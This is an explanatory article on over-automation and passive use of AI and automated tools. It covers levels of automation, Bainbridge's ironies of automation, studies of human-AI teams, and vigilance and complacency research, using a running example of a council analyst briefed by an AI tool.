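# Over-automation and the passive user: why tools that do too much can reduce human engagement

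## What over-automation and passive use mean

Automation is the use of a machine to do part of a task that a person did or could do. Examples include an aircraft's autopilot and an AI system that drafts a report from a one-line request. Over-automation is automation past the point where the loss from the user's reduced engagement exceeds the gain in speed, quality or ease. The loss arises because people who do less of a task may fall into passive use, which means accepting the machine's output without producing, questioning or testing any of it.

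Psychologists and engineers have studied people who work alongside machines since the 1940s, first radar operators and later pilots and control-room staff. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, has extended this research to offices, schools and programming. Some researchers hold that too much automation makes users passive and that this does harm. Others blame poor feedback from the machines, argue that handing work over is often sensible, or doubt that an attentive human always improves the result.

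The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation narrowly, as covering only functions that a human used to perform. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the textbook chapter *Automation*, use a wider definition that also includes functions a person conceivably could perform. The wider definition fits AI better. For example, a program that summarises ten thousand letters overnight is doing a reader's work, even though no clerk ever did it at that speed.

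### Stages and levels of automation

The usual way to describe how much a machine does comes from deep-sea engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles that carry sensors and mechanical arms, and examined how the operator's control varies with the degree of automation. Their work is the origin of a ten-level scale, which Hornbæk and colleagues give in roughly this form:

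| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes every decision without help |
| 2 | The machine offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The machine narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The machine suggests one option |
| 5 | The machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The machine carries it out unless the person objects within a set time |
| 7 | The machine acts, then informs the person |
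| 8 | The machine acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The machine acts and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The machine acts alone and takes no account of the person |

At level 5, an inattentive person who does nothing blocks every action the system proposes, but at level 6 the same inaction allows them all.

The scale describes who picks an action and who carries it out. By that point a machine may already have done much of the thinking, by selecting what the person gets to look at and working out what it means. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore added a second dimension. They divided what a machine can do into four stages, which follow the order in which a person handles information:

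1. Gathering information, as when a radar sensor turns to follow a target or a program sorts messages by priority.
2. Analysing it, as when a program projects a factory's output from past readings.
3. Choosing an action, as when a program plans a route around bad weather.
4. Carrying the action out.

Each stage has its own level of automation. A hospital could let a program make the whole diagnosis and leave the treatment to the doctor, or do the reverse. Hornbæk and colleagues illustrate the levels with the systems that keep aircraft from hitting the ground. A system that recommends a manoeuvre the pilot may ignore is at level 4. One that takes control when the pilot fails to act is somewhere between levels 5 and 8, depending on how long it waits and what it reports.

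The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, judged on both dimensions, which are the stages it covers and how independently it acts in each. With everything else equal, the degree is higher when the machine acts more independently within a stage or reaches a later stage. But suppose one program analyzes all the evidence and leaves the decision open, while another does no analysis and only suggests a decision. There is no common unit for comparing how much the two automate.

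The scheme is old but in daily use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's AI agents by risk, places its own levels in a line of descent from the undersea scale. (An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human input.)

### An analyst, a committee and 40 documents

Suppose a town council committee must decide whether to pay for a flood barrier. An analyst has to brief it from 40 documents: engineering surveys, cost estimates, insurance figures and residents' letters. Without a tool, she opens all of them, notes where they conflict, makes up her mind and writes a memo. This takes most of a week, and she skims the last ten documents because she is tired, so her unaided work is not an ideal standard for judging a tool.

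A tool that **ranks** the documents by relevance helps her gather information, but she still reads, compares, chooses and writes. She loses very little if she reads all 40 in the new order, but if she stops after the fifteenth, she misses the other 25 and may not know why the tool ranked them low. Document 31 might be a letter from a retired engineer pointing out that the main survey measured the river in a dry year.

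A tool that summarises documents takes over much of the analysis. The user reads 40 summary paragraphs and still has to compare them and reach a conclusion, but she no longer sees the original wording, tables and hedges. For example, two cost estimates may differ because one omits maintenance. If the summaries give only the totals, she sees the disagreement but not its cause. If the tool merges everything into a single overview, she may not see the disagreement at all. She can easily open the originals, but summaries drop the kind of details that would have given her a reason to.

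Next, the tool **recommends** building the barrier at the northern site and lists its reasons. The analyst can agree or object, but she no longer has to form a view before she reads one, and she doesn't see the options rejected early or the weights that ruled them out. Hornbæk and colleagues observe that choosing an action, unlike drawing an inference, always involves assumptions about costs and values, stated or not. How many flooded cellars justify the expense is a political question, and the recommendation already contains an answer to it. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) point out that a person in this position starts from the system's output and reasons backwards to what might justify it, which can introduce bias. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but the description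 fits the analyst well.

Finally, the tool **writes and sends** the memo, and she only has to answer for it. She does not see the text before the committee does, so she cannot catch mistakes. She also never argues the case in her own sentences, an exercise that tends to expose gaps. When a councillor asks what was wrong with the southern site, she has to look it up. Researchers call a severe form of this the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people whose task a machine has been doing are poor at noticing its failures and taking over.

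This last step can also be automated to different levels. The tool might send the memo when she clicks "approve" (level 5), send it at five o'clock unless she objects (level 6), or send it and notify her afterwards (level 7). Only level 5 requires her to act before the memo is sent, and even then she can click "approve" without reading it.

Which of these tools the analyst gets does not depend on how capable the underlying AI is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's autonomy, the extent to which it operates without user involvement, is a design decision separate from its capability. They make the point with a task much like hers. A user asks an agent for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, its tools and the request stay fixed, and only the user's role varies:

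- As an *operator*, the user plans the research, finds the reports and calls on the agent for a summary or a search term.
- As a *collaborator*, the user edits the agent's plan and splits the work with it, perhaps delegating the reading and keeping the data analysis.
- As a *consultant*, the user gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and does the work.
- As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when a specified risk calls for a green light.
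- As an *observer*, the user can only monitor.

A very capable agent can therefore leave its user most of the work, if its developer wants that.

### When more automation becomes too much

A further step of automation is over-automation when the harm from reduced user engagement outweighs the gain in speed, quality or ease. A high degree of automation alone therefore does not qualify.

Whether the time saved justifies the added risk depends on the stakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that the recommendation saves the analyst four hours, but she misses a bad decision in two more cases out of every hundred because she no longer forms her own view first. If undoing a bad decision about the barrier takes 1,000 hours of work, the expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 hours, five times the saving. If the same tool picks a caterer for the committee's lunch and a mistake takes five hours to fix,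 the expected loss is six minutes, too little to justify insisting on her full attention. Holmberg and colleagues, who would like many decision tools to automate less, accept that high automation can be both acceptable and beneficial where stakes are low or time is short.

Whether a design is over-automation also depends on how reliable the tool is. If its recommendations are better than the ones she would reach alone, that improvement belongs in *G*, and it may outweigh the errors she now misses. A design that was over-automation with an older model may therefore stop being so with a more reliable one.

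Errors are only one part of *L*. A trainee analyst who never compares two surveys does not learn to compare surveys, even if every memo is right. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a paper on learners who use AI assistants, draws on a distinction from education research between harmless offloading and offloading the work a task is meant to teach. It explains that learners may misjudge which kind they are doing because handing over a problem saves effort now, while solving it themselves brings little immediate reward. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reviews three studies by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 participants, in which people who shifted mental work onto an external aid did better on the task but worse on an unexpected memory test.

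Designers seldom weigh the costs and benefits of automating each function. A popular strategy, which Hornbæk and colleagues call maximum automation, is to give the machine every function it can perform. People are left with whatever was too hard or too expensive to automate, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the drawbacks of this arrangement in 1983. Weighing each function is more attractive, but Hornbæk and colleagues warn that it needs accurate modelling, which is difficult in practice because the analyst has no ready figure like "two in a hundred". The saving and the loss can also fall on different people, as when the analyst saves an afternoon but the town gets the barrier.

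### Engagement is mental work on the content

Engagement here means mental work on the content of a task. An analyst is engaged when she asks why two cost estimates differ, and she may be just as engaged when she sits still, thinking hard about one page of a survey. She is not engaged when she spends an hour typing "shorter", "more formal" and "add a table", though she looks busy.

Counting how often someone uses AI misses this difference. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) gives the example of two people who each call on an AI system ten times, one to polish language and the other to generate a core argument. Their logs could look alike even though they have done very different amounts of their own thinking. A person can also read all 40 documents without taking any of them in, so a low degree of automation doesn't guarantee engagement either, as Holmberg and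 colleagues concede.

Technology companies use "user engagement" differently, to mean how much time people spend in an app and how often they return or click. This kind of engagement can rise while mental engagement falls. A feed that someone scrolls for three hours scores high on the commercial measure but may require hardly any thought, while a tool that prompts thought with one good question and then closes scores low.

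### Passive use and deliberate delegation

People have always used aids to spare themselves mental effort, such as writing an appointment in a calendar. The psychologists Risko and Gilbert named this cognitive offloading. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' mathematics work, describes offloading as handing over a narrow job, such as arithmetic, while keeping control of how the whole problem gets solved. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast offloading with what they call cognitive surrender, in which the user "no longer constructs an answer, but adopts one" from an external system, with minimal scrutiny.

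Cognitive surrender is close to passive use and, like offloading, it can be deliberate. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), a paper about software teams, notes that a team may knowingly give up understanding of its own code for speed. It is therefore better to treat passive use as a description of what someone does with an output, and to ask separately whether it was wise. Passive use also differs from reliance, the extent to which people adopt AI output in their own judgement. An analyst who checks a recommendation against the surveys and then follows it relies on the tool heavily without being passive. Nor is passive use the same as automation complacency, which means checking a system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Someone who passively uses a very reliable tool for a trivial matter is not complacent.

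Deliberate delegation means choosing which part of a task to hand over and having some reason to trust the person or tool that does it. The line between this and passive use is hard to draw in practice.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen would not fault a manager merely for signing a trusted colleague's report without reading it. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes a form of trust in which we rely on something while putting its reliability out of mind, and argues that limited beings often have to live this way. Such trust can grow out of deliberation, and the manager may have spent years checking this colleague's work before she stopped. If her signature merely releases the report, she has simply delegated the work. But if readers take it to mean that a second person checked the report, the signature misleads them, because they are relying on the colleague alone.

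The grounds for trust change when an AI tool replaces the colleague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trusting someone means relying on their competence and willingness, and being open to betrayal. It is unclear what willingness would mean for a program. Nguyen thinks trust doesn't require willingness, since climbers trust their ropes. But a climber can inspect a rope and knows its history, and the analyst may have neither advantage with a recently updated tool.

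A driver who follows satellite navigation has handed over the choice of route, at about level 4, but still does the driving. Shaw and Nave list following Google Maps through unfamiliar streets among the habits that led them to the idea of surrender. That term seems harsh for a visitor trying to reach a hotel, because she has given up only one narrow task and will still brake at a closed road whatever the directions are. It seems less harsh for someone who uses navigation every day in her own city. Dahmani and Bohbot found that habitual GPS use had a negative effect on spatial memory, and *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* also cites their study. Delegating the route may be sensible on each trip, even if the habit harms her spatial memory in a way she could not notice from any single trip.

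Suppose someone asks an AI system to summarise a long report because she wants only the gist. She doesn't question or test the summary, so her use is passive by definition. That is reasonable if she just wants to talk about the report over lunch, because nobody is relying on her to have studied it. But if a committee later asks her for a briefing and she pastes in the same summary, it replaces reading that other people assume she did, even though she never decided to skip it.

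## The argument that too much automation makes users passive

The best-known version of this argument comes from industrial plants. According to Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, operators' errors contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, and managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for systems without human operators. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this approach could make things worse. She wrote mainly about process industries, where people in a control room supervise machinery that mostly runs itself. She used "irony" to mean circumstances that produce the opposite of what one would expect.

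### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's first ironies concern designers. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to eliminate them, but designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble. Designers also can't automate everything, and nobody may have thought about how to support the operator in the arbitrary collection of tasks that remains. Because these tasks include dealing with abnormal events, the operator may matter more as the system becomes more advanced.

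Automation also erodes the skills operators need for these events. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Without practice, experienced operators start to perform like beginners. Yet they usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Their knowledge of the plant fades too, since people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation of operators would not have them.

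Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who suddenly has to take over must act on minimal information.

Even just watching the machine and calling for help is hard to do for long. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source where something important rarely happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to monitor the machine, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control.

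Bainbridge thought another irony of monitoring was more serious: a company installs a control system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. The computer may weigh more factors, and faster, than anyone can follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how it could be good enough to assess them.

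Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes the job that automation leaves to operators as very boring but very responsible. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. Companies train operators to follow procedures, then rely on their intelligence when the procedures don't cover a situation. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training because their operators so rarely intervene.

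A last irony, which she offered as speculation, is that a display so clear that operators can take it in without thinking might teach them little about the plant. Memory research suggested that people remember information better the more they process its meaning.

Some of the studies in Bainbridge's short review complicate the idea that automation makes people passive. In one, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. In another, manual control worked better for a single simple task, while an autopilot helped in a complex cockpit simulator. Bainbridge also did not recommend less automation everywhere. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were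 unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. The design researcher Donald Norman later proposed that many of these problems arise instead because machines give people too little feedback.

### From operators to consumers

Gerhard Fischer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, extended the concern from control rooms to everyday computing. In *Beyond "Couch Potatoes"*, published as a two-page conference paper in 1998 and in full in 2002, he argues that many new media, like television, limit people to being consumers. Even professionals could end up in this role. Early medical expert systems, which reasoned from rules supplied by specialists, left skilled doctors answering "yes" or "no" to the program's prompts.

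Fischer's alternative is the designer, by which he means anyone who actively contributes to an activity they find meaningful. His example is a shop where children make their own jewellery from materials it supplies. Making things takes more effort than choosing among finished products, but people who make things get stuck, which shows them what they haven't understood. He therefore wants computers to give people the means to debate and create, not just "predigested information".

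Unlike Bainbridge, who worried that operators may fail to save the plant, Fischer worries that consumers may miss the chance to shape a product, even if the product is good. His evidence is mostly experience from his own research and teaching. For example, his students had little patience with slow networks when he asked them to browse the web, but much more when they were building their own sites. That fits his view, though the students may simply have enjoyed building sites more than browsing.

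*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) reviews early studies of generative AI users alongside older research on automation. It describes a shift from production to evaluation, in which people spend less time writing text or code and more time judging what a machine wrote. Some programmers compared working with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, to proofreading. In one experiment, Copilot users failed to finish their tasks more often than people with ordinary autocomplete, and those who did finish were no faster. A programmer in another study missed an error in generated code and felt they would have understood the code better if they had written it.

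Simkute and colleagues attribute such problems partly to reduced situation awareness, or knowing what is happening in a task, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They add that the shift is only relative, since writing a prompt is also a kind of production. The tools in these studies were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the failure rates are out of date, but the change in the user's role still applies because users still have to read the code, even when it is better.

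Many of the programmers in the review found checking AI output tiring and frustrating, while others skimmed it. "Passive" describes only those who skimmed. The others were working hard, but without the background they would have gained by writing the code themselves.

*Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) summarises a workshop of 56 researchers, designers and other thinkers. One concern was a shift from actively seeking information to passively consuming what AI generates. One contribution explained this with the philosopher John Dewey's account of reflective thinking, which begins in doubt and requires people to hold off judgement while they inquire. A polished, agreeable answer may remove the doubt and leave people with the illusion that they fully understand. The summary treats this as a hypothesis and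 calls for experiments on which features of AI output affect critical thinking.

### Four premises and three harms

Put together, these works suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Automation moves the user from producing to receiving or monitoring.
2. People who only receive or monitor process the content less.
3. Less processing means more missed errors now and less skill later.
4. The user still needs to catch errors or to understand.

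If all four premises hold, some automation does harm by making its users passive. It is over-automation when that harm exceeds the gain.

Experiments can test the first three premises. The fourth is partly about what people need and value, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. For example, someone who divides two numbers on a calculator thinks through the division less than someone who does it on paper, and after enough years may forget how to do long division. Few people would call the calculator over-automated, because most of its users no longer need that skill.

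The argument also covers three separate harms, each of which depends on the fourth premise in a different way. Harm to safety falls on the people affected by an undetected error, such as a patient or the residents of a town behind a badly placed flood barrier. It is a reason to keep the user engaged only if she would then catch more of the machine's errors than she adds of her own. Harm to the user's abilities matters if she will need them later, to work without the tool or to judge its output. Harm to authorship and agency occurs when the work no longer expresses the user's own thinking or serves aims she has chosen. This can happen even when the output has no errors, but it matters only if she or someone else has reason to care whose thinking it was.

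### When the machine is better than its checker

The safety version of the fourth premise is doubtful if people make the machine's decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54).

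Two tasks from one of these experiments show the difference. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same in both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A passive user who accepted every answer from the AI would have scored 73% on both tasks. That is four points higher than people who used their own judgement on the hotel reviews, but 17 points lower than those who did so on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, and that people who are bad at it are not.

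A little arithmetic shows how demanding the checker's job becomes. Suppose a machine is right in a share *p* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors, but also replaces a share *w* of its right answers with wrong ones. Their joint accuracy is

*p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is higher than *p* only if *c*/*w* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). For a machine that is right 73% of the time, the reviewer must be about 2.7 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer. At 99% accuracy, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. This counts all mistakes equally. A reviewer who prevents one fatal error may be worth a dozen harmless wrong corrections.

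Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that outperformed the kind of doctors who would likely check its work. It questions a simulated patient, orders tests and revises its hypotheses before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. In an earlier, less fair comparison, doctors got 19.9% of cases right, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* noted that they could not consult textbooks, search engines or colleagues.

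Suppose the machine diagnoses 1,000 of the hardest cases, getting 830 right and 170 wrong, and a generalist then reviews them. If she corrects 20% of its errors, she gains 34 correct diagnoses. If she also wrongly overrules it in 5% of the cases it got right, she loses about 42. Both rates are invented. Microsoft's figures come from simulations and compare the machine with doctors working without it, so they do not show how well a doctor would review its diagnoses. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the researchers will next test how well the system triages patients in emergency waiting rooms.

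Newer evidence shows the same overall pattern with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites studies in which people followed AI when it was wrong and discounted it when it was right. More engagement might reduce the first mistake but make the second more common.

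The objection from competence therefore defeats any general claim that users need to catch errors, but it leaves two gaps. First, in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision, which is only one way to combine them. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though its moderator analyses are exploratory and cannot show that the division caused the improvement. Second, neither analysis measured how people's skills changed over months or years, so the objection does not answer the claim that automation harms people's abilities.

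### Delegation and the extended mind

A second objection is that people are entitled to decide what they want to think about. Fischer largely agrees. Most people do not want to build their own house or write their own software, and he is content to be just a consumer of car radios and mobile phones. He sees a problem only when someone wants to be a designer in an activity that matters to them but has to be a consumer, or when they have to design something they would rather just use. For example, a tool wastes its user's time if it makes her reflect on every step of a job she finds pointless.

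Tankelevitch and colleagues similarly question the word "laziness", asking when it is really a reallocation of resources. If the flood-barrier analyst lets a tool format her references and uses the hour it saves to compare the surveys, she is more engaged with her work as a whole, even though she is less engaged with the formatting.

This objection holds when the user knows what she is giving up and bears the consequences herself. Often one of these conditions isn't met. An employer may choose the tool and set a quota that leaves no time to read its output. A student may not notice what she has failed to learn until an exam. Learning experiments have tested this possibility directly. As with the flood barrier, the risk may fall mostly on other people.

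The philosopher Andy Clark poses a deeper challenge by arguing that using an external aid can be a way of thinking, not a substitute for it. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. The notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without hesitation. They suggest, less firmly, that it also matters that he consciously accepted each entry at some earlier time.

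If they are right, measuring the analyst's skill without her tool is like measuring Otto's memory without his notebook. The relevant skill is that of the person and the aid together, so a decline in what the person can do alone may be no loss. Trusting the aid without checking it each time is not a fault either, since Inga does not check her memory before setting off for the museum.

But Otto's notebook contains things he once learned and accepted, whereas the AI's recommendation to build at the northern site contains judgements about costs and risks that the analyst never made. An assistant that stored her own notes and earlier decisions would be closer to the notebook. The extended-mind view is therefore a good answer to the claim that every lost unaided skill is a harm, but a weaker answer to the question of whose judgement the memo expresses. The view also assumes that the aid stays available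 and reliable, which the analyst cannot ensure when another company runs the tool and can change it overnight.

### Reasons to stay involved with a reliable machine

Defenders of the fourth premise can accept much of this and still argue that users need to understand for reasons other than catching errors.

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, applies Bainbridge's lessons about automation to AI assistants and recommends keeping a human in charge. It concedes that human oversight does not always improve outcomes and that machines may be more accurate at some predictions and diagnoses. But it argues that oversight makes clear who is accountable and who must consider what a recommendation would mean in the circumstances. It accepts much lighter oversight where stakes are low and the AI's behaviour is well understood.

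Accountability is a good reason for someone to understand a decision well enough to explain and defend it, but a poor reason to have her approve decisions she cannot assess. The same article cites a warning that people get most of the blame for accidents even when the system was badly designed, and a supervisor in name only is easy to blame. If the analyst cannot judge the recommendation, it would be fairer to hold the tool's maker or the council responsible for relying on it. Supervision is harder when agents complete whole tasks, because the supervisor has much more to understand.

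The user may also have aims that the machine has no information about, even if it gets every fact right. A diagnosis has a right answer, at least in a test, but the choice of treatment depends on what the patient is willing to risk for a longer life.

Fischer argues that in design, people work out what the problem is while they are trying to solve it. This can make it hard to tell a machine one's aims at the start and let it do the rest, although that sometimes works. A study of manufacturing designers in the review by Simkute and colleagues supports Fischer's argument. The AI tool required the designers to specify parameters in advance, which they found difficult because they normally settled these step by step. In the same way, the analyst may realise that she cares about access to the riverbank only when she sees that one plan would close it off. If the tool compares the plans for her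 and shows her only the one it ranks highest, she may never realise this.

Finally, people may value understanding for itself. In *The text is not the product*, the philosopher Herzog (2026) questions the common assumption that academics and their students produce text, which generative AI has made hard to ignore. If the point of an essay is for the student to understand something, having a machine write a better one does not achieve that. One contribution to the workshop that Tankelevitch and colleagues summarise goes further, arguing that acquiring and evaluating knowledge supports psychological well-being because it meets needs for autonomy and competence. Journalists in another contribution welcomed AI's help but strongly resisted letting it generate the core ideas of their work. However, while some writers want to shape every sentence, others are happier searching through generated material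 for something valuable.

These reasons affect the three harms differently once a machine is nearly always right. If it is right in 999 cases out of 1,000, the harm to safety is no longer much of an argument for keeping the user engaged. The one wrong answer may still cause a disaster, but a person who has seen hundreds of correct ones is unlikely to notice it, and a second automatic check or a safe shutdown may protect people better.

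Some of the harm to abilities remains. Users will still lose skills, but most will need them only if the tool fails or becomes unavailable. Some people, though not every user, must also stay skilled enough to check that the machine is still right 999 times out of 1,000, especially when its maker updates it or people start using it for new kinds of cases.

Making the machine more accurate does least to reduce the harm to authorship and agency, because that harm never depended on the machine's mistakes. The harm may even grow, since users have less reason to reject its recommendations. But it arises in far fewer tasks than the other harms do, and sorting invoices, for example, is not one of them. It does arise when a councillor votes for the northern site on a flawless recommendation without considering what the town should give up for it, because she has not exercised the judgement that voters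 elected her to use.

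## Why people check reliable machines less

During the Second World War, psychologists began to study why people miss rare events, starting with radar operators watching screens where almost nothing happened. Later experiments had people supervise an automated system while doing other work. The results are relevant to two premises of the argument about passive users: that people who only monitor process the content less, and that they miss more errors as a result.

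### Watching for rare signals

British airmen on patrol over the Bay of Biscay watched their radar screens for blips from German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Research Council, these men were extensively trained and clearly motivated, but they missed more and more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated it in the laboratory.

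Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test that Mackworth designed. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, and the observer had to report each skip. Some people watched for one or two hours without a rest, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

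People missed more skips after the first half-hour. The National Research Council chapter puts the fall in accuracy at about 10% after 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. A half-hour break restored performance completely. Mackworth told some observers to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this had no effect. Others had to listen for a telephone call while they watched, which made them worse overall. When they were called after an hour and encouraged to try harder, their performance rose sharply.

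The size of the decline depends on the task. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that the loss was small when the signal stayed still, as when a light gets brighter, and that nearly all of it occurred within about 35 minutes. Moving signals like Mackworth's pointer produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. Teichner thought the evidence was weak because most studies gave people little practice, few measured how well they could detect the signal when fresh, and none met the standards Teichner had set at the start.

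Observers may miss a signal because they have become worse at telling it from the background or because they require more evidence before reporting it. Psychologists call the first a loss of sensitivity and the second a stricter criterion. In many studies, correct reports and false alarms fall together, which suggests a stricter criterion, perhaps because observers learn how rare the signals are. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, adds that observers may look away or daydream for part of the session. This also reduces both kinds of report, so it is hard to distinguish from the other explanations.

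People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. As a machine improves, its errors become rarer, so the person supervising it will probably catch a smaller share of them.

### Supervising a machine while doing other work

Most people who supervise automation also have something else to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a test of 40 people in this situation, using a flight simulation on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the set-up in detail for 24 people. Each person used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at the right level, while a program monitored four meters for malfunctions, shown by a pointer moving away from the middle of its scale.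 When the program detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the program corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key.

Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. In the constant-reliability condition, the program caught 14 of them (87.5%) in every block for half the people and nine (56.25%) for the other half. In the variable-reliability condition, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions. The experimenters told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but also said that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

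The two conditions did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. After the fourth block, people in the variable condition caught more than 80% of the faults that the program missed, while people in the constant condition still caught few. The 1993 paper reports that the difference was substantial after about 20 minutes under automation, and it attributes the poor performance to complacency. When the experimenters switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, people in the constant condition improved but still did worse than those in the variable condition. This is an early example of people performing poorly when they take over after automation fails.

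People in the constant condition did about equally badly whether the program caught 56% of faults or 87.5%. They seem to have relaxed because the program was consistent, not because it was good. The researchers had expected consistency to matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that this attitude hardens each time the device behaves the same way. But the experiment had only 24 people in four subgroups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability.

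The 1993 paper also tested people who had only the meters to watch. They detected the program's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable. Complacency is therefore different from the decline Mackworth found, which set in when people had nothing else to do. The length of the signals may explain why these people did not decline too. A faulty meter stayed off-centre for ten seconds, whereas a skip on Mackworth's clock was over almost at once. Vigilance studies have found that people catch longer signals more easily, up to about four seconds.

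### Attention, complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research that followed in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and explained complacency by how people divide their limited attention. When an automated task competes with manual ones, people give more attention to the manual tasks, which will not get done without them, and less to the automated task, which usually runs without their help. This explains why the effect disappeared when the meters were the only task.

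One result from the simulator fits this explanation less well. If people in the variable condition were paying more attention to the meters, they should have had less left for the joystick and the fuel, yet they did those tasks just as well as everyone else. Perhaps they had attention to spare. If so, people in the constant condition could have caught many more faults without doing much worse at their other tasks.

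The same review compares complacency with automation bias, which means following a machine's suggestion in place of other available evidence. The flood-barrier analyst would be complacent if she never opened the surveys behind an AI summary when the stakes warranted reading them. If she opened them, saw that the main survey measured the river in a dry year, and still recommended the northern site because the tool suggested it, she would be showing automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Someone who does not look at the other evidence has only the machine's suggestion to go on, and someone who only glances at that evidence may take in too little to change her mind.

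Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment on each kind of error.

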